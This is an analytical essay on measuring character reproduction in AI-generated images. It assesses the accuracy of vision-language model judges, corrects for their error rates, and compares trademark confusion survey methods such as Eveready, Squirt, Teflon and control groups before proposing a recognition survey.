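Hoag and colleagues summarize the results for all seven models as recall above 0.8 and precision below 0.6. That is roughly right, but precision for Mario was between 0.63 and 0.82, and recall fell to between 0.70 and 0.79 for two models on Batman and two on Spider-Man. GPT-4o mini had the best precision for Mario after seeing labelled examples, but it still accepted about 26 of the 72 lookalikes. Some of the printed figures can't be right. The paper reports that GPT-4o found every Batman with a precision of 0.39, but only about 102 of the 200 pictures showed Batman, so GPT-4o would have had to answer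 yes about 260 times.

The lookalikes were deliberately difficult. Xu and colleagues also asked the models about copyright infringement, while the human voters judged resemblance. A cautious model might say that a figure infringes copyright even if it wouldn't identify the figure as Mario.

When the team asked GPT-4o mini to explain its false positives, its answers included features such as Mario's hat and moustache, Superman's cape and Spider-Man's pose. But the team had asked for "a plausible reason" why the picture infringed, so these answers may be justifications invented afterwards.

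Some judges of this type compare the picture with a particular work. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has several models debate whether a generated picture is substantially similar to a copyrighted one, following a legal test that sets aside unprotected elements before comparing the rest. This could help once someone has identified a likely source, but a generic request doesn't specify one.

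### Whether to name the character

CopyCat used GPT-4V as its judge and reported that the model agreed with the human majority on 82.5% of pictures. For that figure, the team asked GPT-4V whether it detected "any copyrighted character" and, if so, which one. The question didn't mention the target character, although CopyCat's score counts whether a picture shows that character. The team also tried a version that named the character.

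| Judge and characters | Agreement without the name | Agreement with the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, original characters | 82.5% (κ = 0.65) | 69% (κ = 0.39) |
| LLaVA-34b, original characters | 78% (κ = 0.56) | 66.5% (κ = 0.35) |
| Claude Sonnet, original characters | 71% (κ = 0.43) | 65.5% (κ = 0.33) |
| GPT-4V, 50 other characters | 80% (κ = 0.52) | 58.4% (κ = 0.26) |
| Claude Sonnet, 50 other characters | 78% (κ = 0.49) | 49.1% (κ = 0.15) |

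Naming the character made every judge worse, and on the second set Claude did slightly worse than chance. The published figures don't separate false positives from misses, but most of the extra errors were probably false positives. Reading "Mario" could make a model more likely to answer yes when it sees a red cap, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model overlook him.

These models are old, and newer ones may be less suggestible, but the exact wording of the judge's instructions still matters. *COPYLENS* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite those instructions so that the judge's verdicts match human labels more closely. On its collection of more than 7,000 labelled pictures, this improved detection by 5% to 10% over other recent methods.

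Sony's judge, an open model called Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, receives neither the character's name nor the prompt that produced the picture. It reports whether the picture contains any character, celebrity or logo, and gives one name. Hoag and colleagues instruct it to count partial, stylized and altered depictions, but to answer no if the figure is too generic for a single name. Under these rules, Meta AI's images of ordinary people in Mario's clothes would probably count as Mario. If there are several candidates, the judge chooses one by size, then by how central it is, then by fame, so it does not record a small, obscure character beside Batman.

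Counting any character suits a generic request because the request has no target character. If "video game plumber" produces Luigi instead of Mario, the image still reproduces a character that the user did not ask for. But Sony's rule also counts a sports logo on an original plumber's shirt, so an evaluator interested only in characters should keep the character names and remove the logos. In pictures with a single subject, Sony's judge correctly named 89.6% of the subjects that it correctly detected.

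An open question fails when the judge can't recognize the character. Hoag and colleagues found that famous subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones, but warned that their judge may have exaggerated the difference. The judge's misses could account for all of it. If both groups actually appeared in 30% of pictures, but the judge recognized 90% of the famous subjects and 53% of the others, the measured rates would be 27% and 16%, which is also a ratio of 1.7.

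Reference pictures can fill this gap. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) has a model compare each generated picture with a reference and decide whether both show the same character design. On clear-cut control pictures, neither of its two judges accepted any of the 528 that should not have matched, and they accepted 216 and 215 of the 216 that should have. (One of them had helped to select those 216, so its score is less impressive.) But the judges differed on the pictures that the experiment was about, so the measured advantage of one generation method depended on which judge was used.

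A sensible compromise is to ask the judge to name any character it recognizes in each picture, then compare the figures it didn't name with references for characters it is likely to miss. Some of the references should be wrong on purpose, because a judge that matches a plumber to both Mario and an unrelated character provides little evidence that the plumber is Mario.

### What Sony's validation implies

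Hoag and colleagues tested 14 candidate judges on 14,809 pictures, of which 6,885 showed the intended subject and 7,924 did not. About 60% of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the rest from the web. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had the best accuracy, 67.7%, and the best F1 score, 71.3%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of correct yes answers, *FP* the number of false positives and *FN* the number of misses. An accuracy of 67.7% means that *FP* + *FN* is about 4,783. Putting this into the formula gives a *TP* of about 5,942, and the other numbers follow:

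| | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows the intended subject | 5,942 | 943 |
| Picture does not | 3,840 | 4,084 |

Recall is therefore about 86% and precision about 61%. The false-positive rate, the share of negative pictures that got a yes answer, is about 48%. These figures fit the team's description of the Qwen3-VL models as having high recall and moderate precision.

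An F1 score of 71.3% is weak evidence for the claim by Hoag and colleagues that their judge is substantially better than earlier models. A judge that answered yes to everything would score 63.5% on this set, which is more than the weakest of the 14 models scored, and about 67% on the pictures from Xu and colleagues.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the true rate can be calculated from the observed one. Let *t* be the true share of pictures with a protected character. The judge's yes answers come from the real characters it finds and from its false positives:

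observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Specificity is the share of negative pictures that the judge correctly rejects, so 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sony's validation figures give a sensitivity of 0.863 and a specificity of 0.515. The judge would therefore flag 48.5% of the pictures if none had protected content and 86.3% if all of them did, so the observed rate should always fall between those two values.

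Most of the systems had observed rates of 30% to 45%. Putting these into the formula gives

(0.30 + 0.515 − 1) / 0.378 ≈ −49%

(0.45 + 0.515 − 1) / 0.378 ≈ −9%

The correction gives negative rates for the three open models, which had uncorrected rates of 34%, 35% and 44%. A share of pictures can't be negative, and refusals can't explain the problem because these models refused nothing. For models that do refuse prompts, the rate needs adjusting first, because Sony divides by all prompts, including those that returned no picture, while the correction applies only to pictures. Google's Imagen 4 had a rate of 49% and refused 5% of prompts, so the judge answered yes to about 52% of its pictures. The corrected rate is 8%, which is possible but hard to believe when a third of the prompts name their subject.

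The formula is correct, so the judge's error rates must have been different on the benchmark's pictures, and the benchmark results confirm this. When FLUX.1-dev, an open model, received 30-word descriptions of celebrities, the judge answered yes for only 1% of prompts. As long as a judge is more likely to accept a real subject than a false one, its false-positive rate can't exceed its overall rate of yes answers, so here it was at most about 1%. When Amazon's Nova Canvas received 60-word descriptions of video game characters, the judge answered yes for 9% of prompts, or about 13% of pictures after excluding refusals. Its false-positive rate on those pictures was therefore at most about 13%.

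### Why the validation pictures were harder

One possible explanation is that the pictures labelled negative were unusually difficult. Hoag and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a named subject, or searched the web for one, and labelled the picture negative if the subject was not there. A failed attempt to draw Wonder Woman may have her tiara and colours but the wrong face. A picture from a generic request would rarely resemble her that closely.

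The labels are another possible explanation. The human checkers recorded whether a picture showed the *intended* subject, but the judge had to look for *any* protected subject. If a search for Luigi returned a picture of Mario, the checker would label it negative and the judge would correctly answer yes, which would count as a false positive. The checkers also noted whether a picture contained several protected subjects, but that wouldn't identify a picture of Mario alone.

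Mislabelled pictures could explain the whole discrepancy only if they were common. If the judge's real false-positive rate was 10%, and it recognized unintended subjects as often as intended ones, about half of the negative pictures would need to contain some other protected subject. That share is possible for web pictures, since any visible company logo counts, but it seems high for generated ones. Both explanations are probably partly right.

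The following table shows how much this matters. It takes an observed rate of 35% with no refusals, and keeps the sensitivity at 86.3%.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 15% | 28% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 48.5% | −36% (impossible) |

The observed 35% could therefore be too low or far too high. The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain, because the validation set has positive pictures for only 123 of the 201 subjects. It doesn't measure how well the judge recognizes the other 78, which are presumably among the less famous.

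Comparisons between systems are more robust, but judge errors shrink the differences. According to the formula, an observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With Sony's validation figures, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 8. *PROPS* (2026), which tests whether generators keep an object's current look across scenes, found smaller gaps between five systems with its automated judge than with a human annotator. The ranking should hold if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system, but it may not if one system draws cartoons and another makes photographs, or if one produces many more near misses.

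### Labelling a sample of the test's own pictures

Hoag and colleagues had no human labels for the pictures in their main experiment. Labelling a random subset would have removed most of the uncertainty, because they could then have measured the judge's error rates on pictures from that experiment.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* chooses the subset efficiently. It groups the pictures by whether two automated judges both accept them, both reject them or disagree. A person labels some pictures from each group, and the results are weighted by group size. In the study, 200 labels were enough to estimate the judges' accuracy over 2,880 pictures.

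The same method can estimate the rate itself. In this invented example, a test has produced 10,000 pictures and people label 200 from each group:

| Automated judges | Pictures in the test | Labelled pictures with a character |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 2,500 | 180 of 200 |
| They disagree | 1,000 | 90 of 200 |
| Both reject | 6,500 | 4 of 200 |

The estimate for the whole test is

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 28.3%

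with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Labelling 600 pictures at random would give a margin of about 3.6 points. (Both margins are wider if many pictures come from the same prompt.) The evaluator doesn't need the correction formula or any assumption about how the judges performed elsewhere, because inaccurate judges make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

When characters are rare, people and the judge need to divide the work differently. In the example with 10 characters in 10,000 pictures, people could check all of the roughly 200 pictures that the judge accepted and remove the false positives. Misses are harder to deal with, because even if people checked 1,000 of the rejected pictures and found no characters, as many as 0.3% of the rejected pictures could still show one. That would be about 30 characters, three times the number in the whole test.

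At least three people should label each picture, working separately. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* used a single author as its labeller, so it couldn't report how far people agree. The labellers should not see the prompt, the name of the system or the automated judge's answer. The annotator for *PROPS* did not see the system's name or the judge's answer. For obscure characters, labellers also need reference pictures, which they should consult only after writing down what they recognize unaided.

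The evaluator should choose the wording of the automated judge's question before measuring results, using pictures that are not part of the measurement. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to keep rewording the question until the results look right. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* avoided this by using only control pictures to choose one judge's question.

The report should include kappa between the people, kappa between the people and the automated judge, and the full table of yes and no answers. Simple agreement is misleading when characters are rare. If 1% of pictures show one, a judge that always answers no agrees with the people 99% of the time, but its kappa is 0. With the full table, readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity without working backwards from F1. The report should also break the table down by type of picture, because *PROPS* found the lowest agreement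 in a group where the object was often small or partly hidden, and small characters in the background are likely to lower agreement too.

### Grading near misses

A yes-or-no label treats a woman in a red cap with an M on it the same as either Mario or an ordinary plumber. A graded scale records how close the picture comes:

| Grade | What the picture shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to a protected character | A plumber with a moustache |
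| 1 | One distinctive element on a different figure | A woman with a blowtorch and a cap with Mario's M |
| 2 | Most of the costume on a different figure | Meta AI's ordinary people dressed as Mario |
| 3 | The character with changed details, or blended with another | Mario's face and build in Sonic's colours |
| 4 | The character in a familiar form | Mario as he appears in the games |

Labellers should also write down every character they recognize and the features they recognized it by. If the prompt asked for a red cap, the evaluator can then ignore the cap without showing labellers the prompt. An image that blends two characters will have two names listed but should still count only once in the overall rate.

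For a scale like this, weighted kappa is better than the ordinary version because it treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 0 and 4:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *o_ij* / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *e_ij*

Here *o_ij* is the share of pictures that one person graded *i* and the other graded *j*, and *e_ij* is the share expected by chance.

The evaluator should decide before the test which grade counts as a reproduction, then publish the results for the neighbouring cut-offs too. If 12% of pictures reach grade 3 and 13% reach grade 2, it makes little difference whether a costume counts. But if 30% reach grade 2, counting a costume makes the reported rate two and a half times as high.

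## How trademark courts and survey experts measure confusion

A viewer can recognize Mario in a picture without thinking that Nintendo made or approved the picture. Trademark law deals with what people believe about who made or approved a product, and lawyers have used surveys to measure those beliefs since 1921. A survey about generated images would face many of the same difficulties, because people guess, pick up hints from the questions, and name famous companies even when nothing they are shown points to one.

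### What a court has to decide

A US court deciding likelihood of confusion asks whether an appreciable number of reasonably careful buyers would probably be mistaken about who makes or sponsors a product. That number doesn't have to be a majority. In *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*, Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) describe the test as requiring a better-than-even chance that the share of confused buyers exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 20%, a 60% chance that a quarter of buyers are confused meets the test, but a 10% chance that all buyers are confused does not.

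Judges use a list of factors to decide whether confusion is likely. New York's federal courts use the eight from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961), and California's use the eight from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979). Seven are roughly the same on both lists: the strength of the older mark, the similarity of the marks, how closely related the products are, whether one business is likely to expand into the other's market, any actual confusion, the defendant's intentions, and how much care buyers take. *Polaroid* also includes the quality of the defendant's product, and *Sleekcraft* includes the marketing channels. Judges weigh the factors together rather than adding up points.

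Lawyers usually offer surveys as evidence of actual confusion, although survey respondents haven't bought the wrong product. Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer who commissioned many such surveys, writes in The Trademark Reporter (2023) that the answers only support an inference that buyers are likely to be confused. A survey isn't compulsory, but some courts have inferred from the lack of one that the results would have been bad for the trademark owner, according to Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of the scientific evidence manual for US judges.

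### Eveready: one product and an open question

Union Carbide sold batteries under the name Eveready. In 1969 another company began importing lamps and small bulbs labelled "Ever-Ready". Union Carbide's expert showed people one of the lamps and asked who they thought "puts out" the lamp, what made them think so, and what other products the same company put out.

When survey respondents were asked who made a lamp, only 0.6% named the battery maker Union Carbide, but 54.6% said that the lamp's maker also made batteries. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted the answers about batteries as evidence of confusion, because buyers can rely on a brand without knowing who owns it. A survey about Mario should likewise count "whoever makes the Mario games" as well as "Nintendo".

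Today's Eveready surveys usually ask who makes or puts out the product, whether that company has a connection with any other, and whether any other company approved or sponsored the product. Each question has a follow-up asking why. Respondents see only the newer product, so they can name the older brand only from memory.

The original survey had no control group. Swann suspects that many people said "batteries" simply because they had just read "Ever-Ready" on the lamp. The trial judge had similar doubts and gave the survey little weight. An earlier survey about Cadillac boats had the same problem. One person had "no idea" who made the boat, but answered "car" when the interviewer asked what else the company made.

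### Squirt: both brands together

SquirtCo had sold a grapefruit drink called Squirt for about 40 years when Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst. Interviewers in Chicago played 152 women radio advertisements for both drinks and two other products, then asked whether Squirt and Quirst came from the same company or different companies. Of the women, 34% said the same company, 55% said different companies, and 11% volunteered that they didn't know.

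Interviewers also questioned 476 shoppers in Phoenix, but published accounts differ on how many were confused. Beebe and colleagues report that 110 of them, or 23%, said "same company". Swann says that only 61 did, and that the court added 53 who had answered "different companies" but whose reasons sounded confused to the judge. If Swann is right, almost half of the reported confusion came from the judge's reading of shoppers' explanations. In 1980 the appeals court treated a result of about 25% as enough to support a finding of likely confusion.

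Experts have since replaced the pair of names with a lineup of products. In a 1993 dispute over barbecue sauces, respondents first saw a shelf with Raging Bull sauce and nine other products. They then saw Bull's-Eye sauce and four other products, one at a time, and said whether each came from the same company as a product on the shelf. A control group saw a sauce called Texas Best instead of Raging Bull. Net confusion was 26%.

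The extra products disguise the purpose of the survey only if the product being tested doesn't stand out among them. In a case about food processors, the defendant's machine was the only one of five without a feeding chute. The court compared it to a bearded man in a police lineup with four clean-shaven men.

### Teflon: brand or ordinary word

The Teflon format tests whether a word is still a brand name. The format comes from a dispute between DuPont, which owned the Teflon trademark, and a company that sold zippers under the name Eflon. The zipper company argued that "Teflon" had become the ordinary word for non-stick coatings, so nobody could own it. DuPont's survey gave people a series of names and asked whether each was a brand name or a common name.

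| Name | Respondents who called it a brand |
|---|---|
| Jell-O | 75% |
| Teflon | 68% |
| Aspirin | 13% |

The answers for Jell-O and aspirin showed that people understood the difference between brand names and common names, and DuPont kept its trademark. Modern versions of the survey begin with a short lesson on that difference, followed by practice questions.

The comparison names matter because people will call many things brands. In a survey that the Supreme Court relied on in 2020, 74.8% of respondents thought "Booking.com" was a brand, but 33% said the same of "Washingmachine.com", which didn't belong to any company. The ".com" ending therefore probably accounts for part of Booking.com's result.

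An adapted version of this format could help with doubtful prompts, although the format doesn't measure confusion. People could say whether "protocol droid" is a general term for a kind of robot or a name from a particular film series, and answer the same question about "robot" and "R2-D2" for comparison.

### Choosing between Eveready and Squirt

An Eveready survey suits brands that people already know, while a Squirt survey suits lesser-known brands that buyers see close together, such as on a supermarket shelf. If buyers neither know the older brand nor see the two near each other, they have little opportunity to confuse them, but a Squirt survey can make them seem confused because it shows them both brands.

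In a dispute over Workforce socks, sold at Sears, and Workforce jeans, sold at Gap, the sock company's survey presented the two together, and 35% of respondents said they came from the same company. Gap's expert, Hans Zeisel, instead studied how many people knew the brands and were likely to encounter both. He put the likelihood of confusion below 1%.

Experts disagree about how famous a brand has to be for an Eveready survey to be suitable. The older view was that it had to be "top of mind", meaning among the first brands people name when they think of the product. In a 1997 case over *The Book of Virtues* and *The Children's Book of Virtues*, a Squirt survey found 36% confusion and an Eveready-type survey found 6.6%. The court thought the lower figure could be a serious underestimate because the older book wasn't top of mind. It also found the Squirt survey's question ambiguous, and gave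 neither survey much weight.

A 2019 experiment by the survey expert Hal Poret is good evidence against the strict rule. Only 3% of people thought of Kix cereal without prompting, but 25% connected it with an invented snack bar called Kixx. People can evidently recall an unusual name when they see something very similar. Other researchers now recommend checking how many people recognize the brand when they hear its name.

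A low Eveready result can still mean two different things:

share who name the brand = share who know it × share of those people who connect it with the product

If 20% of respondents know the brand and 10% of all respondents name it, half of the people who could make the connection did so. If 80% know it, the same 10% means only one in eight did. Swann finds this breakdown useful in borderline cases but opposes reporting confusion only among people who know the brand, because the legal question is about buyers in general. A survey using a picture of Zatanna, whom many viewers wouldn't know, would also have to choose between reporting results for all viewers and only for those who know her.

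### Control groups and net confusion

Some people name a famous brand whatever they see, so a raw percentage overstates the effect of the disputed feature. The remedy is an experiment. The expert randomly assigns respondents to a test group, which sees the disputed product, or a control group, which sees a matched product without the disputed feature. Both groups answer the same questions, and then

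net confusion = % confused in the test group − % giving the same answer in the control group

In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals* (2009), measured confusion was 51.9% in the test group and 26.5% in the control group, so net confusion was 25.4%. Just over half of the apparent confusion would have occurred without the disputed feature.

Subtraction removes the effects of guessing, earlier beliefs and suggestive wording, as long as they affect both groups equally. It also adds uncertainty, because both percentages have a margin of error. With *n* people in each group, the 95% margin for the difference is about

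1.96 × √( [*c*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ) + *c*ₖ(1 − *c*ₖ)] / *n* )

where *c*ₜ and *c*ₖ are the shares in the test and control groups. If each group in *CytoSport* had 200 people (an invented number), the margin would be about 9 percentage points, and the true net figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 35%.

Randomly assigning people to groups is different from randomly selecting them from the public. Most trademark surveys use paid online panels, whose members are not a random sample of the public. Diamond and colleagues consider these panels generally good enough for comparing two randomly assigned groups of relevant people. The panels are less reliable for estimating exactly what share of a population holds some belief.

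The hardest part is choosing the control. Diamond and colleagues recommend that it share as many characteristics as possible with the test product, except the one being tested. A survey about estate agents' signs came close to this. The defendant's sign had red, white and blue bars like those of RE/MAX, but the name "Trend Setter Realty" in large letters. About 25% of people thought it promoted RE/MAX. When the expert removed the red and blue bars, only 2.7% did.

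A control that is too similar to the protected product makes net confusion too low. The bourbon maker Maker's Mark, known for the dripping red wax on its bottles, objected to a rival's dripping red seal. The survey's control bottle had a red seal without drips, which the court thought might itself have confused people. Subtracting the control group's answers would then remove some of the confusion the survey was supposed to measure.

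If the control differs too much from the product being tested, the measured net confusion may be too high. The snack company Kind claimed rights in a combination of six packaging features, including a transparent window and a black band listing health benefits. Its expert compared Clif's new wrapper with an old one that had none of the six, and found net confusion of 15%. The court accepted the criticism that this comparison couldn't show whether people were confused by the whole combination or by just one or two features that any company may use, such as the window.

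Several controls can separate such features, for instance one with a different typeface and another with different colours. Choosing a control for a picture of Mario would raise the same problem. A control showing a plumber in a red cap might still remind people of him, but a landscape would remove the plumber and the cartoon style as well as the character.

### Who answers, and what they see

A confusion survey should usually question potential buyers of the newer product. In a dispute between Domino sugar and Domino's Pizza, the sugar company surveyed women who did most of their household's food shopping. When asked what else the maker of Domino's pizza produced, 71% said sugar. The appeals court rejected the survey because it should have questioned likely pizza buyers. People at running events know more about running-shoe designs than the average buyer, so a survey of them would exaggerate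 how recognizable a design is.

The questions that determine who can take part in a survey must not reveal its topic. If the survey is about Sunshine orange juice, the expert should ask which brands people buy, not whether they buy Sunshine.

A survey's setting should also resemble the market. The maker of Buffalo Trace bourbon, which has a buffalo on its label, sued the maker of a zinfandel with a buffalo on its bottle. The bourbon maker's expert showed people the bourbon for five seconds and then a row of zinfandels, and reported 46% confusion. The defendant's expert used a display of 13 bottles that a shopper might see in a grocery or liquor store, and found no confusion. The court preferred the second survey because shoppers were unlikely to encounter the products the way the first survey presented them.

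Lawyers for the shoe company Arche ran a survey that had several flaws. They sent an employee, a drama student, to a New York park wearing the defendant's shoes. She approached 46 people who looked rich enough to buy Arche's shoes, which were more expensive, and asked them to identify the pair she was wearing. She didn't always follow the script, and she had instructions to recruit as witnesses anyone who gave the answer the lawyers wanted.

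To avoid this kind of bias, neither the interviewer nor the respondent should know who is paying for a survey or what result the sponsor wants.

### Questions, guesses and coding

A leading question suggests its own answer. In 1984 an appeals court rejected a survey that Universal had used to argue that Nintendo's game *Donkey Kong* infringed its rights in King Kong. The interviewers had asked whether the makers of the King Kong films had approved the game. Most people would not have thought of those companies if the question hadn't mentioned them. Similarly, naming the character made the vision-language models in the CopyCat tests judge less accurately.

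The answer options in a survey can also lead people. A survey about a shampoo commercial asked how many brands each woman in a product test had tried, and offered "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five or more". The correct answer was one, but 95% of respondents chose a higher number. Yes-or-no questions introduce a different bias, because people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Across several studies, this tendency inflated the results by about 10%.

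Diamond and colleagues advise asking general questions before specific ones, because a specific question can influence answers to a later general one. Respondents also tend to choose the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear one, so the expert should vary the order of the options.

Offering "don't know" as an answer reduces guessing, but it may also let people who have an opinion avoid stating it. A stricter method first asks respondents whether they have an opinion, then puts the main question only to those who say they do. This gives a cautious estimate, since some people with opinions will say no to avoid further questions.

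Someone has to sort the written answers to open questions into categories. Ideally, several people do this separately, without knowing what the survey is meant to prove, and the expert reports how often they agree. Careless or biased sorting can change the result substantially. In a dispute over a Tropicana commercial, Coca-Cola's expert concluded that 43% of respondents thought it showed the juice as fresh-squeezed, but the judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. In litigation, the other side normally receives the full answers and can check the sorting. A published study of generated images could release its answers so that readers can do the same.

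Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often can't tell what caused their own judgments, and give a plausible reason instead. In the same issue of The Trademark Reporter, the trademark lawyer Charles Henn therefore argues that experts should rely on the control group, not on explanations, for evidence of what caused respondents' answers. Asking respondents "why" can still show that someone misunderstood the question.

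Survey answers can also reflect beliefs about the law. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, one survey respondent was sure that the toy company had to get permission to copy the bottle. Justice Sotomayor warned that such answers may reflect a mistaken belief that every parody needs permission. The same problem could arise in a survey that asks whether Nintendo approved a picture of Mario, since some people may say yes only because they assume the law requires approval.

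### Which percentages count as high

Courts most often look for confusion among 20% to 25% of the relevant buyers, and sometimes accept 15%, according to Beebe and colleagues. A leading trademark treatise by J. Thomas McCarthy mentions 10% as a threshold. None of these figures is a reliable rule, as individual surveys show.

| Dispute | Format | Confused | How the court treated the result |
|---|---|---|---|
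| Ever-Ready lamps | Eveready | 54.6% | Accepted as evidence of likely confusion |
| Buffalo Trace bourbon and a zinfandel | Squirt | 46% | Found the setting unrealistic |
| Pam and Pan-Lite cooking sprays | Eveready variant | 38% net | Appeals court said the trial judge had rejected it too early |
| Bull's-Eye and Raging Bull sauces | Squirt | 26% net | Accepted as support for likely confusion |
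| Squirt and Quirst | Squirt | About 25% | Accepted as support for likely confusion |
| Kind and Clif bars | Test and control wrappers | 15% net | Criticized the control |
| Jordache and Lardashe jeans | Squirt | 14% | Criticized the side-by-side comparison |

The percentages aren't comparable because some subtract the control group's result and others don't. In *CytoSport*, leaving out the control would have doubled the result. The survey format also matters. Swann has suggested that a well-run Eveready survey should need less than 10% net confusion and a Squirt survey more than 10%, but admits he knows of no case or psychological research that supports this.

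Trademark law sets no percentage for what counts as an "appreciable number" of confused buyers, and a survey is only part of the evidence. In the Ever-Ready case, the names sounded identical and nearly everyone knew the older brand, so Swann thinks Union Carbide would have won without a survey. Beebe and colleagues regret that the appeals court compared the survey's percentage with those from earlier cases, because lists of percentages leave out the details that made each result convincing or weak.

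### How sure respondents are

The standard formats count a hesitant answer the same as a confident one. Beebe and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding a question about certainty. In one experiment, 102 people saw two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose labels both show a pair of lips. They said whether the vodkas came from the same company, and then how sure they were. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

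| Certainty | Same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or very likely | 16 | 35 |
| Somewhat likely | 7 | 24 |
| Just guessing | 2 | 9 |

Another nine said they didn't know. The conventional result is 25 out of 102, or 24.5%, which would be enough for many courts, but only 15.7% were confident that the vodkas came from the same company.

Excluding unsure respondents had a much larger effect in an Eveready survey of 1,034 people about a wine brand called Winebud. In the original litigation survey, 24% of respondents had connected the brand with the brewer of Budweiser. In the new survey, 183 people (17.7%) did. Of these, 81 said they were just guessing and 64 thought their answer only somewhat likely to be correct, which left 38 confident people, or 3.7% of the sample.

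A later Teflon survey on whether "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand name also showed that answers may be unstable when respondents are uncertain. In the litigation survey, 55% called it a brand. In the later survey, only 27% did, and nearly half were unsure. The two surveys agreed closely on easier names such as Sun Chips.

Beebe and colleagues recommend counting only "definitely" and "very likely" answers, since people are more likely to act on beliefs they hold firmly. They also describe the first trademark survey submitted to an American court, in 1921, in which a psychologist tested whether people mistook the name Chero-Cola for Coca-Cola and had them sort their answers by certainty. In his first experiment, 28% made the mistake, and most of those people were absolutely certain.

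One objection to the new rule is that it treats everyone who hesitates as not confused. In the vodka experiment, most of the hesitant people had leaned towards "different companies". Without the hesitant answers on either side, 16 of the remaining 51 people (31%) thought the vodkas came from the same company, compared with 27% of everyone who gave an answer. Including the hesitant answers therefore did not inflate the measured confusion. The experiments had no control groups, because the researchers were studying the questions and not the brands, so even the figures for confident answers don't measure net confusion.

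People may also have good reason to be unsure. Few shoppers know who owns a vodka brand, and someone who thinks a wine probably comes from Budweiser's brewer might buy it on that basis. But "bud" may only remind people of Budweiser, and courts have held that bringing another brand to mind is not the same as confusion. Control groups don't correct for this, because a control name without "bud" wouldn't remind people of the beer. The best solution is probably to ask both groups how certain they are, then subtract the control group's result from the test group's, once for all answers and once for only the confident ones.

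### Guessing famous names

When people don't know who makes something, they often name the market leader. Zeisel measured this in the dispute over cooking sprays. He showed shoppers photographs of six grocery products, including Pan-Lite, and asked them to recall the brand names. Of those who recalled a name for the spray, 45% said Pam. When he replaced Pan-Lite with another competitor, 7% still said Pam, so the net figure was 38%.

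Judge Richard Posner, who called survey methods "black arts", raised a similar concern in a 2013 case about Cracker Barrel cheese and Cracker Barrel Old Country Store ham. He thought people who saw the ham might simply guess that its maker also sold cheese. Swann answers that the survey controlled for this, but concedes that it should also have controlled for the fame of the cheese brand. In a survey about cartoon characters, people who guessed would probably name Disney or Pixar.

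### Courts that distrust surveys

English judges have long been suspicious of surveys in trade mark cases. In *Interflora v. Marks & Spencer* (2012), the Court of Appeal said that judges should admit a survey only if it is likely to be of real value and worth its cost. English courts assess confusion from the viewpoint of the "average consumer", a legal standard that a judge can often apply to everyday goods without statistical evidence. The judge in the *Getty* case, for instance, relied on only three pictures.

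This approach avoids expensive arguments between experts, but a judge may know far more or less about a brand than the people who buy it. Some American courts are also sceptical of surveys, and the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has moved away from relying on them.

### Language models as respondents

Social scientists have begun to ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people of a particular age, sex or political party. The models' average answers can come close to those of real people, but the answers tend to vary too little from one simulated person to the next, and they can change with the wording or the version of the model.

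A bigger problem for confusion surveys is that a model trained on much of the web may name brands that hardly any shopper would, while an Eveready survey depends on which brands come to people's minds. The model might identify Zatanna immediately, and prompting it to answer like a typical shopper may not realistically reproduce a shopper's unfamiliarity with her. Also, 400 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 400 people, because the same training shapes all of them. Collecting more answers would make the margin of error look smaller without correcting any of the model's mistakes.

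Models are better suited to testing a draft questionnaire. An expert could use them to find ambiguous or leading questions before trying the survey on a small group of real people, usually 25 to 75.

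## A recognition survey for generated images

Some people will call any cartoon plumber Mario, so a survey that only counted how many people named him would overstate how often a generator copies the character. A survey can correct for this with a control group, as trademark experts do when they calculate net confusion. *Net recognition* is the percentage of people who name the character after seeing a generated picture, minus the percentage who name it after seeing a matched control picture.

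No study covered here includes a controlled survey like this on generated characters, although lawyers may have commissioned some without publishing them. The litigation consultancy IMS Legal has asked whether experts could adapt a confusion survey to AI-generated music, after the song "Heart on My Sleeve" left listeners wondering whether they were hearing Drake and The Weeknd. The design below is a proposal, and its survey results are invented.

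### People and pictures

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how recognizable Mario is in one system's responses to "video game plumber". The right respondents depend on what the pictures are for. If a shop owner plans to print them on children's T-shirts, the survey should question people who buy children's clothes, who would probably recognize fewer characters than people who play a lot of video games. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* made sure in advance that its judges knew the characters. Doing that here would spoil an open-ended question, because respondents would already have the answer in mind.

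The system makes several hundred pictures with different random seeds, and each person in the test group sees one, chosen at random. They see only one because someone who has just recognized Mario will look for him in the next picture. The draw has to include dull and malformed pictures, because a survey of the most striking examples would show only that the system can produce a recognizable Mario, which the 2024 demonstrations already established.

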